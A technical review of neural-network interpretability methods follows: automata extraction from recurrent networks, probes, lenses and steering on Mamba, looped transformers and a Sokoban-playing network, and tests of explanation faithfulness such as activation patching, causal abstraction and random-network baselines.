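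In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a Moore-machine version to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicts the next word of a sentence. In the training sentences, women and girls were always subjects and men and boys were always objects. The test sentences reversed this, as in "boys that see girl like woman", but the network's top prediction was still always grammatical. The researchers wanted to find out how the network did this.

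The first machine had a single state and showed only how often each kind of prediction occurred. The second had five states, one each for predicting a noun, a singular verb, a plural verb, "that" and the end of the sentence. It showed that the network simply predicted "that" after almost every noun. This is always grammatical in the test sentences, because a relative clause could follow every noun in them, as in "girl that sees boy". The perfect score on new sentences is therefore less impressive than it looks.

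The one exception was that, after "woman" at the end of a sentence, the network occasionally predicted that the sentence was over, although no training sentence ended with a female noun. The third machine had seven states, including separate ones for singular and plural nouns, so it also showed how the network predicted the right form of the next verb.

The program ran for 38 rounds. Later machines had at most about 50 states and matched the network more closely, but Jacobsson and colleagues found them very difficult to read. They attribute much of the growth in states to the program treating a move that occurred once the same as one that occurred many times. A user can stop the program early for a readable machine or late for a more exact one, but Jacobsson and colleagues give no fidelity figures for the different stages. All the machines describe the network only on the 200 recorded sentences.

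### Learning a machine by asking questions

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) built the machine mainly from the network's outputs. They used L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an acceptor from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, returns a string on which it is wrong.

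Suppose a network accepts strings with an even number of 1s. The algorithm first tests the network on the empty string, "0" and "1". The network accepts the first two and rejects the third. An accepted string and a rejected string cannot lead to the same state, so the machine needs at least two states. The network rejects "10" and accepts "11", which shows where each symbol leads from the second state. The algorithm now has a complete two-state machine and checks whether it is correct.

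The network can answer the first kind of question but not the second, because nobody can run it on infinitely many strings. Comparing the machine and the network on random strings is slow if they rarely disagree. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the proposed machine with a second description of the network, based on its hidden vectors:

1. Begin with all hidden vectors in one cell.
2. Run the same strings through the proposed machine and the network. If they disagree about a string, return it to L* as a counterexample.
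3. Check whether two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the machine. If so, find a continuation that the machine accepts after one string and rejects after the other.
4. Try both continued strings on the network. If its answers differ from the machine's, the machine is wrong and L* gets a counterexample. If they match, the cell is too large, and the program splits it.

The first split divides the space into many cells, because otherwise the program might stop too soon. Each later split adds only one cell. The size of the hidden layer therefore matters much less than it does for a grid, and the program divides a cell only when the network's outputs show that it must. Every state in the final machine reflects a real difference in the network's outputs. But even if the machine and the cells agree completely, the network may still differ from both on strings the program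 did not test.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, two widely used kinds of recurrent network that learn what to keep in memory. It found the correct machine for each of the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds. They then trained nine GRUs with 50 to 500 hidden units on random ten-state machines with three symbols. Within 30 seconds, the extracted machines matched their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings on average, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Eight of the nine extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155. On the same networks, a grid with two intervals per unit had not produced a complete machine after 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete machines often had more than 60,000 states.

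A harder test was the language of balanced parentheses, such as "(a(b))". No finite machine can recognize it completely, because it would need to count to any depth. The networks had learned from examples nested up to 11 deep. With a limit of 400 seconds, Weiss and colleagues compared their way of finding counterexamples with random strings:

| | Agreement with the GRU | Agreement with the LSTM | Depth reached, GRU | Depth reached, LSTM |
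|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with cells | 99.98% | 99.98% | 8 | 8 |
| Random strings | 87.12% | 94.19% | 2 | 3 |

The agreement figures are for the networks' training strings. K-means with up to 100 clusters did not find a machine that handled parentheses correctly at any depth.

The search also exposed errors in the networks. The GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but one of the counterexamples was an unbalanced string that it accepted. An LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the program found that this LSTM accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Testing random strings for 400 seconds revealed no such errors.

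However, the method did not produce a useful description of the email network. After 178 seconds it proposed a machine with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to guessing. L* does not tolerate noise, so every irregularity in the network's behaviour makes the machine larger. Weiss and colleagues report that the method usually times out on networks that have not learned their language properly. It can therefore show that such a network is faulty, but the machine it returns may describe the network's actual behaviour poorly.

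### Do hidden states cluster by meaning?

Methods that cluster hidden vectors assume that vectors in the same cluster represent the same machine state. Casey gave this assumption some theoretical support in 1996 by proving that if a recurrent network robustly learns a language that a finite machine can recognize, its hidden states must be organized in a way that corresponds to that machine. But the proof does not guarantee that a particular clustering program will find the right groups.

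Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested the assumption on 59 languages with known machines. They trained 1,416 networks of four types and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. For about 10,000 hidden vectors per network, they recorded which state the correct machine was in after the same input. They then measured how much each cluster mixed different states:

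ambiguity = − Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to a given state, the sum runs over all states, and the base of the logarithm is the number of states in the correct machine. If the correct machine has four states, a cluster's ambiguity is 0 when all its vectors belong to one state, 0.5 when they are split evenly between two, and 1 when they are split evenly among all four.

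As a first check, they trained logistic regression to predict the state from the hidden vector, and it separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks. There were far more vectors than hidden units, so a perfect score is evidence that the states occupy different regions of the hidden space. Bullinaria's 160 words, by contrast, could be separated under any labels because his network had more hidden units than there were words.

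K-means, which does not receive the correct states, was less successful. With eight times as many clusters as the correct machine has states, it produced perfect clusters in 58% of the networks. The average ambiguity was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. Since k-means did much better with several times as many clusters as states, the networks seem to use several groups of hidden vectors for one state. Extraction still works if the clusters are pure, because the final step merges equivalent states. When Muškardin and colleagues built machines from perfect clusters, merging recovered the correct machines.

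Another program, mean shift, produced perfect clusters in 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but this figure is misleading because the program sometimes divided roughly 2,500 vectors into as many as 1,500 clusters. A cluster with only one or two vectors can hardly be ambiguous, so a perfect score is meaningful only if the number of clusters is also reasonably small.

Clusters became purer as the networks became more accurate during training. They were purest in GRUs and least pure in simple recurrent networks whose hidden activations have no upper limit. The hypothesis therefore holds for most networks that have learned a simple language well, but Muškardin and colleagues warn against relying on it alone in safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving. They did not test natural language, for which there is usually no correct machine to compare with.

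### Extraction since 2024

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that output, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It treats each distinct hidden vector as a state, so there are no clusters to choose. If two sequences lead to exactly the same vector, the network must respond identically to any further input, so assigning both sequences to one state cannot introduce an error. Merging vectors that are only close together could.

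The machines described so far read symbols from a fixed list, but many recurrent networks receive measurements or other decimal numbers. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents a method for very large or infinite sets of inputs. It produces lattice automata, which resemble ordinary state machines but can handle inputs such as lists of decimal numbers.

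*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) returns to clustering hidden vectors, but to produce accurate transducers rather than to explain existing networks. It therefore changes the network's architecture and training to make extraction easier. Success with these modified networks would be weak evidence that the method can explain an ordinary one.

Transformers pose a more basic problem because a standard transformer has no single hidden vector that it updates with each token. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) uses the model's internal representation of the sequence as a substitute. It treats an encoder-only transformer, the kind that reads a whole input at once, as a machine with continuous states, then uses L* to extract a finite one. The paper describes the moves between states as a "simulation", not a true picture of how transformers process the languages studied.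 The extracted machine could have high fidelity, but its states would not be steps that the transformer goes through.

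## Do the methods work on current recurrent models?

The recurrent networks that researchers turned into state machines were small, and most had learned artificial languages. Since 2023, developers have built recurrent language models that perform about as well as transformers of the same size. They have also built transformers that run the same layers several times. Other researchers have analyzed a recurrent network that plays a puzzle game. Methods that read hidden activations have worked on all three kinds of network, with some adjustments. However, most of the language-model experiments use activations that transformers also have, and few examine the recurrent memory.

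### Where each model keeps its state

All three kinds of model reuse their weights and carry a state from one step to the next, but their steps differ:

| | State | Reused weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, a state-space model | numbers in each layer that change with every token | all layers, at every token | next token |
| Huginn-3.5B, a looped transformer | one vector per token that changes with every loop | four blocks of layers, in every loop | next token |
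| Sokoban network | 32 grids of numbers per layer that change three times per move | small kernels, at every square and every update | next move |

In simplified form, a Mamba layer with input x, state s and output y computes

s(t) = A(t) s(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) s(t)

The update applies no function f between one state and the next, so it looks simpler than the update in Wermter's network. But the layer computes A, B and C from the current input instead of using fixed weights, so how long the state retains information depends on the text. Suppose the state is a single number. If A stays at 0.9 for ten tokens, 35% of the original value is left, but if A stays at 0.5, only 0.1% is left. An analyst can't tell from the trained weights alone which of these will happen. Separately from the state, Mamba passes a vector for each token from layer to layer, as a transformer does.

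Huginn loops over its own layers instead of over the text. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two opening blocks, four blocks that run repeatedly and two closing blocks, called the coda. With 16 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4×16 + 2 = 68 blocks, but there are only eight sets of weights. Each weight in the repeated blocks is therefore used 16 times, and it may contribute something different in the second loop than in the fifteenth.

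In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three recurrent layers that run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for every square of the board. The kernels are 3×3 grids of weights that connect each square with its neighbours. A plan can take many updates to develop, so the activations at any one moment may show only an unfinished plan.

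### Probes, lenses and edits on Mamba

In the broadest test, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied several transformer methods to Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent language models. The tuned lens worked without changes. It predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. The logit lens did poorly in Mamba's early layers, where it mostly returned the input token. This happened because Mamba, unlike the other models tested, uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, not because it is recurrent.

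For the probes, they trained Mamba and a transformer of similar size on 11 yes-or-no tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. A probe trained only on easy Alice questions then had to find the correct answers to hard Bob questions. These are the average AUROC scores:

| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
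| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference of averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Scores vary widely between tasks. On Mamba, logistic regression scored 0.97 for judging sentiment but no better than guessing for squaring numbers, and the transformer showed the same pattern. Mamba's averages in the table are slightly higher, but one pair of models is not enough to conclude that recurrent models are easier to probe.

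All these probes and lenses read the vector that passes between layers. Transformers have the same kind of vector, so it is not very surprising that the methods transferred. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a probe could read Mamba's recurrent state.

Paulo and colleagues used the state for steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The usual direction is the average activation for answers that show a behaviour minus the average for answers that do not. This method worked on Mamba without changes, though somewhat less strongly than on the transformer. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in the transformer.

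They then did the same subtraction with the recurrent states. For RWKV, they subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French" and added half the difference just before the reply. The model wrote its story about dogs in French. Ordinary steering adds the direction at every token, but here one addition was enough because the state carried it forward. Using both kinds of steering together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, probably because changing the activations also changes the state.

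Editing the weights required more adaptation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME, a method that treats a weight matrix as a lookup table in which one vector retrieves another. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model give a chosen false answer, such as England instead of France, and changes the matrix so that the subject of the sentence retrieves that vector. In a transformer, ROME edits the output matrix of an MLP layer. Mamba has no separate MLP layers, so the paper tests edits to three different matrices in each layer. To find the states involved in recalling a fact, the paper uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. The results are only a partial guide to where to edit because, as the paper notes, earlier work found that the places identified this way are not always the best ones to change.

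*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) looks at whether Mamba has circuits of the kind that Gao and colleagues found in transformers, a question Paulo and colleagues did not examine. It uses a task already known from GPT-2 small, in which the model has to work out who receives something in a sentence with two names.

### Intermediate steps in looped transformers

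A looped transformer could in principle work through a problem in its hidden activations, one step per loop, without writing the steps down. Lu and colleagues looked for this in Huginn by giving it short arithmetic problems such as "(9 + 8) * 2" and telling it to give only the answer. They decoded the activations after every block with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which first passes the activations through the model's two closing blocks.

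Which lens returned digits depended on the block. After the fourth repeated block, the coda lens returned digits, while the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships". After the first, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification". An analyst using only one lens could easily have concluded that half the blocks contained nothing about arithmetic. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block differs because its output has to work as input to both the next loop and the coda.

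They then chose the most readable block for each lens and tracked 67 arithmetic problems that the model answered correctly. For 2*3+1, step-by-step reasoning should make 6 prominent first and 7 later. Instead, both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most examples the two swapped ranks around the sixth loop, and Lu and colleagues do not explain why.

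This is weak evidence against hidden reasoning in looped transformers generally. Huginn answered only 19% of the full set of sums correctly, so it may be bad at this task. The lenses also read only the last token's activations, so they could have missed the 6 if the model computed it at an earlier position, such as the "3". Lu and colleagues acknowledge that subtler reasoning may exist, and leave activation patching to future work.

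The model's outputs support the same conclusion. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. With written reasoning, accuracy was 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strictly the grader treated the answer's format.

Later studies use tasks whose intermediate values are known in advance. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies CODI, a related design that replaces written reasoning steps with hidden vectors. It tracks when the logit lens first shows each correct intermediate value, since an unusually early appearance would suggest a shortcut. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the lens to looped transformers after every pass, and warns that later passes may not use a value the lens can read.

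### Four views of one Sokoban network

The Sokoban network is the best case for comparing methods, because researchers have studied its outputs, probed its activations, and examined its individual channels and weights. It has 1.29 million weights and was trained by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning program.

The behaviour of a recurrent network that plays Sokoban already suggests that it plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that making the network wait six steps before its first move raises its success rate by 4.7%. Without a forced wait, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles start within the first five steps, and the forced wait removes about 75% of the early ones. The circles seem to give the network time to compute,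 but its moves do not show what it computes.

The researchers trained probes to use the activations at a square to predict the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes' F1 score was 86.4%. The plan developed faster while the player walked in circles, with the score improving by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 for other steps at the same stage of a level. A feedforward network trained on the same game also had a readable plan, with a probe score of 84.5%. Its plan improved from layer to layer but not from move to move, because the network starts from scratch at every move.

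To check that the network uses the plan, the researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction. On hard levels, this changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if success meant that any of the three other directions worked without obviously trapping the box. The same intervention with a similar probe for the player's own moves worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count.

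In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) got a very different result for the player's moves with a separately trained network of the same design. They built levels with a short and a long route and tried to steer the player onto the long one. Steering in the last layer worked 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. The levels probably explain much of the difference, because theirs always offered a workable alternative and the hard levels often did not.

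Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes were not necessary. They inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand and could label 75, of which 59 hold parts of a planned path. For example, one channel is active on squares from which a box will be pushed right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier updates reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the 59.

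They also compared changing the channels directly with the earlier probe results:

| Method | Box moves | Player moves |
|---|---|---|
| Changing labelled channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Pushing along a probe's direction, generous count | 82.5% | 20.7% |

They conclude from this that the probes also rely on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence is good for the player's moves but weak for the boxes, where the margins of error overlap. The probe figures also come from hard levels, while the 2025 paper mostly uses medium ones.

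Once the channels had names, the researchers could read the kernels between them and describe how the network builds a plan:

1. Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets. The first two layers have no function f between them, so the researchers could multiply their weights together without the errors that affect expanded weights in image classifiers.
2. Other kernels extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels allow it to turn.
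3. Walls produce negative activations. These spread back along a path that has hit a wall and erase it.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

The 2024 probe study had found no sign of several plans existing at once or of a way to choose between them, and tentatively concluded that the network does not search. Examining the weights revealed both the coexisting plans and a way to choose between them. When the researchers set the kernels between two competing directions to zero, both paths stayed active. To test the third step, they forced the negative activations to be positive in 512 levels. This stopped the path from being erased in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold short-term plans.

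The kernels also suggested that the network chooses whichever path connects first and has no separate measure of length. To check this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished paths of 13 and 7 moves, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter path was two squares short, it chose the shorter one.

On boards much larger than those in training, the network's activations fade before a path is complete. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25 squares, up from 15×15, and one other level of 40×40 squares. The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40×40 level, but an appendix shows the plan getting stuck at that setting. The output layer accepts only 10×10 boards, so the researchers had to replace it with a probe for larger ones.

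The account does not yet explain when the network switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan. Four other training runs produced similar channels and kernels, so the result is not unique to one network. But this design stores its state as a map of the board, which makes it much easier to tell what a channel represents. Mamba's state has no such layout, so the same approach may not work on it.

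### Methods without a recurrent test

There seems to be no published test of parameter decomposition on a trained recurrent network. Bushnaq and colleagues hope the method will be useful for deep learning in general, but their language model is a transformer, and Vigouroux and Sharkey tested their targeted version on toy models and transformers. Mathematically, the method could be applied to a recurrent network, since any weight matrix can be split into rank-one parts. But a recurrent network uses the same part at every step, so a small error from removing it could grow as the state passes through hundreds of updates.

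*ParaRNN* (2026) divides a network's recurrent weights into blocks with no connections between them, so the network is a sum of smaller recurrent networks that an analyst can study one at a time. This design makes new networks easier to interpret but does not help with existing ones.

The experiments on Mamba, Huginn and the Sokoban network did not extract state machines either. Four boxes and a player can occupy an empty 8×8 board in about 38 million ways, and each arrangement is a different input to the Sokoban network. A state machine would need a separate arrow from every state for each input, so an analyst would first have to group the inputs, which was unnecessary for strings of 0s and 1s.

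## How can an extracted account be tested for faithfulness?

Agreement on outputs cannot show that an account is faithful. Neither can a probe, because it can detect information that the network contains but never uses.

If the tiny feedforward network has a hidden unit 3 that copies hidden unit 2 but has an output weight of zero, a probe can read input 2 perfectly from either unit. But when an analyst presents the input (1, 0), raising hidden unit 2 from 0.12 to 0.73 changes the answer from yes to no, while the same change to hidden unit 3 has no effect. In a network this small, the analyst can also see from the zero weight that hidden unit 3 is unused. In a deep network, many layers can lie between a unit and the output, so the analyst has to change the activation and check whether the output changes.

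Researchers have four main tests. From weakest to strongest, they are agreement on new inputs, ablation, activation patching and causal abstraction.

### Agreement on new inputs

This test works for any description that predicts outputs. For a decision tree from TREPAN it is the only one available, because the tree makes no claim about hidden units. It can reject an account, but it cannot choose between accounts that always give the same answer. Here are two such accounts of the tiny network, the first of them already familiar:

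- Account A: hidden unit 1 registers input 1, and hidden unit 2 registers input 2. The output is yes when only hidden unit 1 is active.
- Account B: hidden unit 1 registers "input 1 without input 2", and hidden unit 2 registers input 2. The output is yes when only hidden unit 1 is active.

Both are right on all four inputs, so there is no further input that could separate them.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a part of the network and checks whether the output changes. The result depends on what replaces the part. On the input (1, 1), setting hidden unit 2 to zero changes the answer from no to yes, as its contribution implied, so the unit looks necessary. However, this unit is never zero in normal use. Setting it to 0.50, its average over the four inputs, gives a weighted sum of −0.50 at the output and leaves the answer at no, so it looks unnecessary.

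*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in pretrained language models, setting neurons' activations to zero led to completely different conclusions about those neurons than replacing the activations with values from other inputs.

Ablation can also miss a part that the network uses, because other parts may take over when that part is removed. And ablation shows only that a part matters, not what information it carries. Accounts A and B both require hidden unit 1 to be active for a yes, so removing the unit doesn't help choose between them.

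### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a technique that overwrites some activations during a run with stored activations from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* illustrates it with two prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and store the activations. This is the source run.
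2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". This is the target run.
3. Repeat the target run, but replace the activation at one layer and one position with the stored one.

If the model now leans towards "Paris", the replaced activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) measures the effect with a formula that, in these terms, is

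effect = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term is an output score from one of the three runs. An effect of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means it reproduced the source run's score.

In the tiny network, take (1, 1) as the source and (1, 0) as the target, and use the weighted sum at the output as the score:

| Copied from (1, 1) into (1, 0) | Weighted sum | Answer | Effect |
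|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.95 | yes | 0 |
| hidden unit 1 | 0.26 | yes | 0.36 |
| hidden unit 2 | −0.27 | no | 0.64 |
| hidden unit 3 | 0.95 | yes | 0 |
| all three | −0.96 | no | 1 |

The idle copy has no effect, although a probe reads it perfectly. The row for hidden unit 1 contradicts both accounts. Input 1 is on in both runs, so account A implies that copying hidden unit 1 should change nothing, but the sum drops by 0.69. Account B implies that the answer should change to no, but it stays at yes.

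The effects of single units add up to 1 here only because the output unit adds their contributions. In deeper networks, the direction of the patch can matter. Suppose a network answers yes if either of two units is on, and both are on in the source run and off in the target run. Copying either unit's "on" value into the target run produces a yes, so each unit is sufficient. Copying either unit's "off" value into the source run changes nothing, because the other unit is still on, so neither is necessary. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call the two directions denoising and noising.

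According to Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, patching has an advantage over other kinds of ablation because each component only takes values that it would really have on some input. However, the combination of old and new activations may never occur naturally, and the patched network may then behave unusually. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews this and other problems, including patches that change the output through a normally dormant pathway. The analyst then discovers a way to control the network instead of the way it works. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

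The choice of source input also affects what the experiment tests. An analyst may want to study how a model picks the right name from a sentence with two names. If the source sentence replaces one of them with a random name, the experiment instead tests how the model prefers a name in the sentence to a random one.

### Causal abstraction

Patching measures the effect of a change to the network, while causal abstraction also requires the account to predict that effect. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory that covers patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering. In the basic test, the analyst matches each variable in the account with a part of the network. The analyst then runs the account and the network on one input, but gives a variable and its matching part the values they take on a second input. Interchange intervention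 accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the account and the network give the same output.

The tiny network has four inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs, counting each input paired with itself. Swapping hidden unit 1 gives these results:

| Account | Correct predictions | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 16 | hidden unit 1 from (1, 1), hidden unit 2 from (0, 0): predicts yes, network answers no |
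| B | 15 of 16 | hidden unit 1 from (1, 1), hidden unit 2 from (1, 0): predicts no, network answers yes |

Swapping hidden unit 2 produces the same combinations and scores. Both accounts have 100% fidelity on ordinary inputs but fail here because hidden unit 1 has an activation of 0.50 for (1, 1), which is neither on nor off. They also tie at 94%, so an analyst who had thought of only one might well accept it.

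Mueller and colleagues apply the test to addition. People adding 17 and 25 carry a one from 7 + 5, while 30 + 47 requires no carry. If a language model also carries, replacing its "carry" activations for 17 + 25 with those for 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama-3.1 8B answers 96% of the additions correctly, but that accuracy doesn't show how it adds. Even with the best method and layer, only 65% of swaps produced the predicted result. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of a carry variable in this model and none in Gemma-2 2B. The models may add numbers in some other way, or they may represent the carry in a form that these methods cannot find.

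*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes causal scrubbing, which tests an account by replacing activations with those from inputs that are equivalent according to the account. If the account is faithful, the network's behaviour should stay the same.

The costs rise with the strength of the test:

| Test | Cost | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on new inputs | one run per input | anything that predicts outputs, including rules, trees and state machines |
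| Ablation | one run per removed part and input | weights, units, features, directions and parts from parameter decomposition |
| Activation patching | two stored runs per pair of inputs, then one run per replaced part | units, layers, features, directions and the connections between components |
| Causal abstraction | one patched run per variable and pair of inputs, plus a search for where each variable is | accounts that name intermediate variables |

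A network with 20 on/off inputs has about a trillion pairs of inputs, so in practice analysts test a sample. When the extracted account is a state machine for a simple recurrent network, swapping the whole hidden vector adds nothing to a test on new sequences, because replacing it with the vector from another sequence has exactly the same effect as presenting that sequence. To learn more, the analyst has to replace only part of the vector, which requires an account of what that part contains.

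### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Mueller and colleagues created it to compare methods on the same tasks, models and pairs of inputs. One half of the benchmark tests methods that search for circuits. It replaces every activation outside the circuit with its value from the paired input and calculates

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

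Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the paired input, and "nothing" means that every component is replaced. If m is 5 for the whole network, −3 for nothing and 3 for the circuit, then f is 6/8 = 0.75. The benchmark measures f for circuits of many sizes and reports the average distance from 1, so the result does not depend on a single size.

Exact patching requires a separate run for every connection. By Bayat Makou and colleagues' count, a language model with 410 million parameters has 80,581 connections between its components. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes. A more accurate version repeats this in several steps between the two inputs. Here are the results for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", together with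 a test on a small network trained to contain a known circuit:

| Method | GPT-2 small, distance from 1 | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance from 1 | Known circuit, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution in several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Surprisingly, the approximation did much better than exact patching on two of the three networks. Exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it. They also point out that exact patching measures each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

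The other half of the benchmark asks where a network stores a particular variable. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice question might first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. These are the interchange accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B at the best layer for each method:

| Unit of analysis | Position of the answer | Country of a city | Carry in addition |
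|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 91% | 64% | 65% |
| Selected single units | 73% | 59% | 58% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 65% | 57% | 55% |
| Whole hidden vector | 68% | 53% | 45% |

The method in the top row, distributed alignment search, adjusts directions in the hidden activations until swapping activations along them has the effect that the account predicts. It trains on the quantity that the benchmark measures, so its lead is unsurprising. The comparison between autoencoder features and single units is fairer because the same procedure selected both, and the features did no better than the units. But the researchers chose the variable in advance, as in the comparisons with probes, and finding a prechosen variable is not what sparse autoencoders do best.

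*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear functions located variables substantially better in a later competition based on the benchmark. This improvement is hard to interpret because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can match any algorithm if there is no limit on how the analyst translates activations into variables. A flexible enough translation can carry out the algorithm itself, much as a large probe can memorize random tags. Causal abstraction is therefore informative only if we also assume something about how networks encode information, such as that each variable has its own direction.

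### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another way to check a method is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. If the method still produces a convincing account, its success on a trained network is weak evidence that its accounts are faithful.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They randomized the language model, whereas Korznikov and colleagues later randomized parts of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on four versions of each Pythia model they used, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters: the trained model, the model before any training, and two versions with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones. One of these last two kept the trained matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back.

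For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features, then used each description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens. The scores for trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but in smaller models the random versions scored lower. As a control, the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

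The apparent meaning of features in a random network may come from the input words themselves. The network still receives the same vector whenever the same word occurs, so a feature can respond to that word and get an accurate description without the network having learned anything. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In every layer of the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range. Training therefore changes the features, but the usual score does not measure this difference. The researchers do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

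*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces the effect with a version of BERT, an early language model, that has random weights. A probe on its activations could still distinguish positive from negative film reviews to some extent.

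Many of these baselines take little compute. An analyst can randomize one block of layers or rotate the activations at random, often with only one extra run. Twenty random versions are enough for a basic significance test, because a real network would beat all of them by luck only once in 21 times. Checking a sparse autoencoder this way takes more compute, since the analyst must train a separate autoencoder for each random network.

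### Several accounts that pass the same tests

Accounts A and B tied because neither was quite right, but incompatible accounts can also tie with perfect scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to answer yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

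They found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers on their own. They then interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in every way consistent with its activations. There were about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two different algorithms for the task and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 places with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

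The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five units. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

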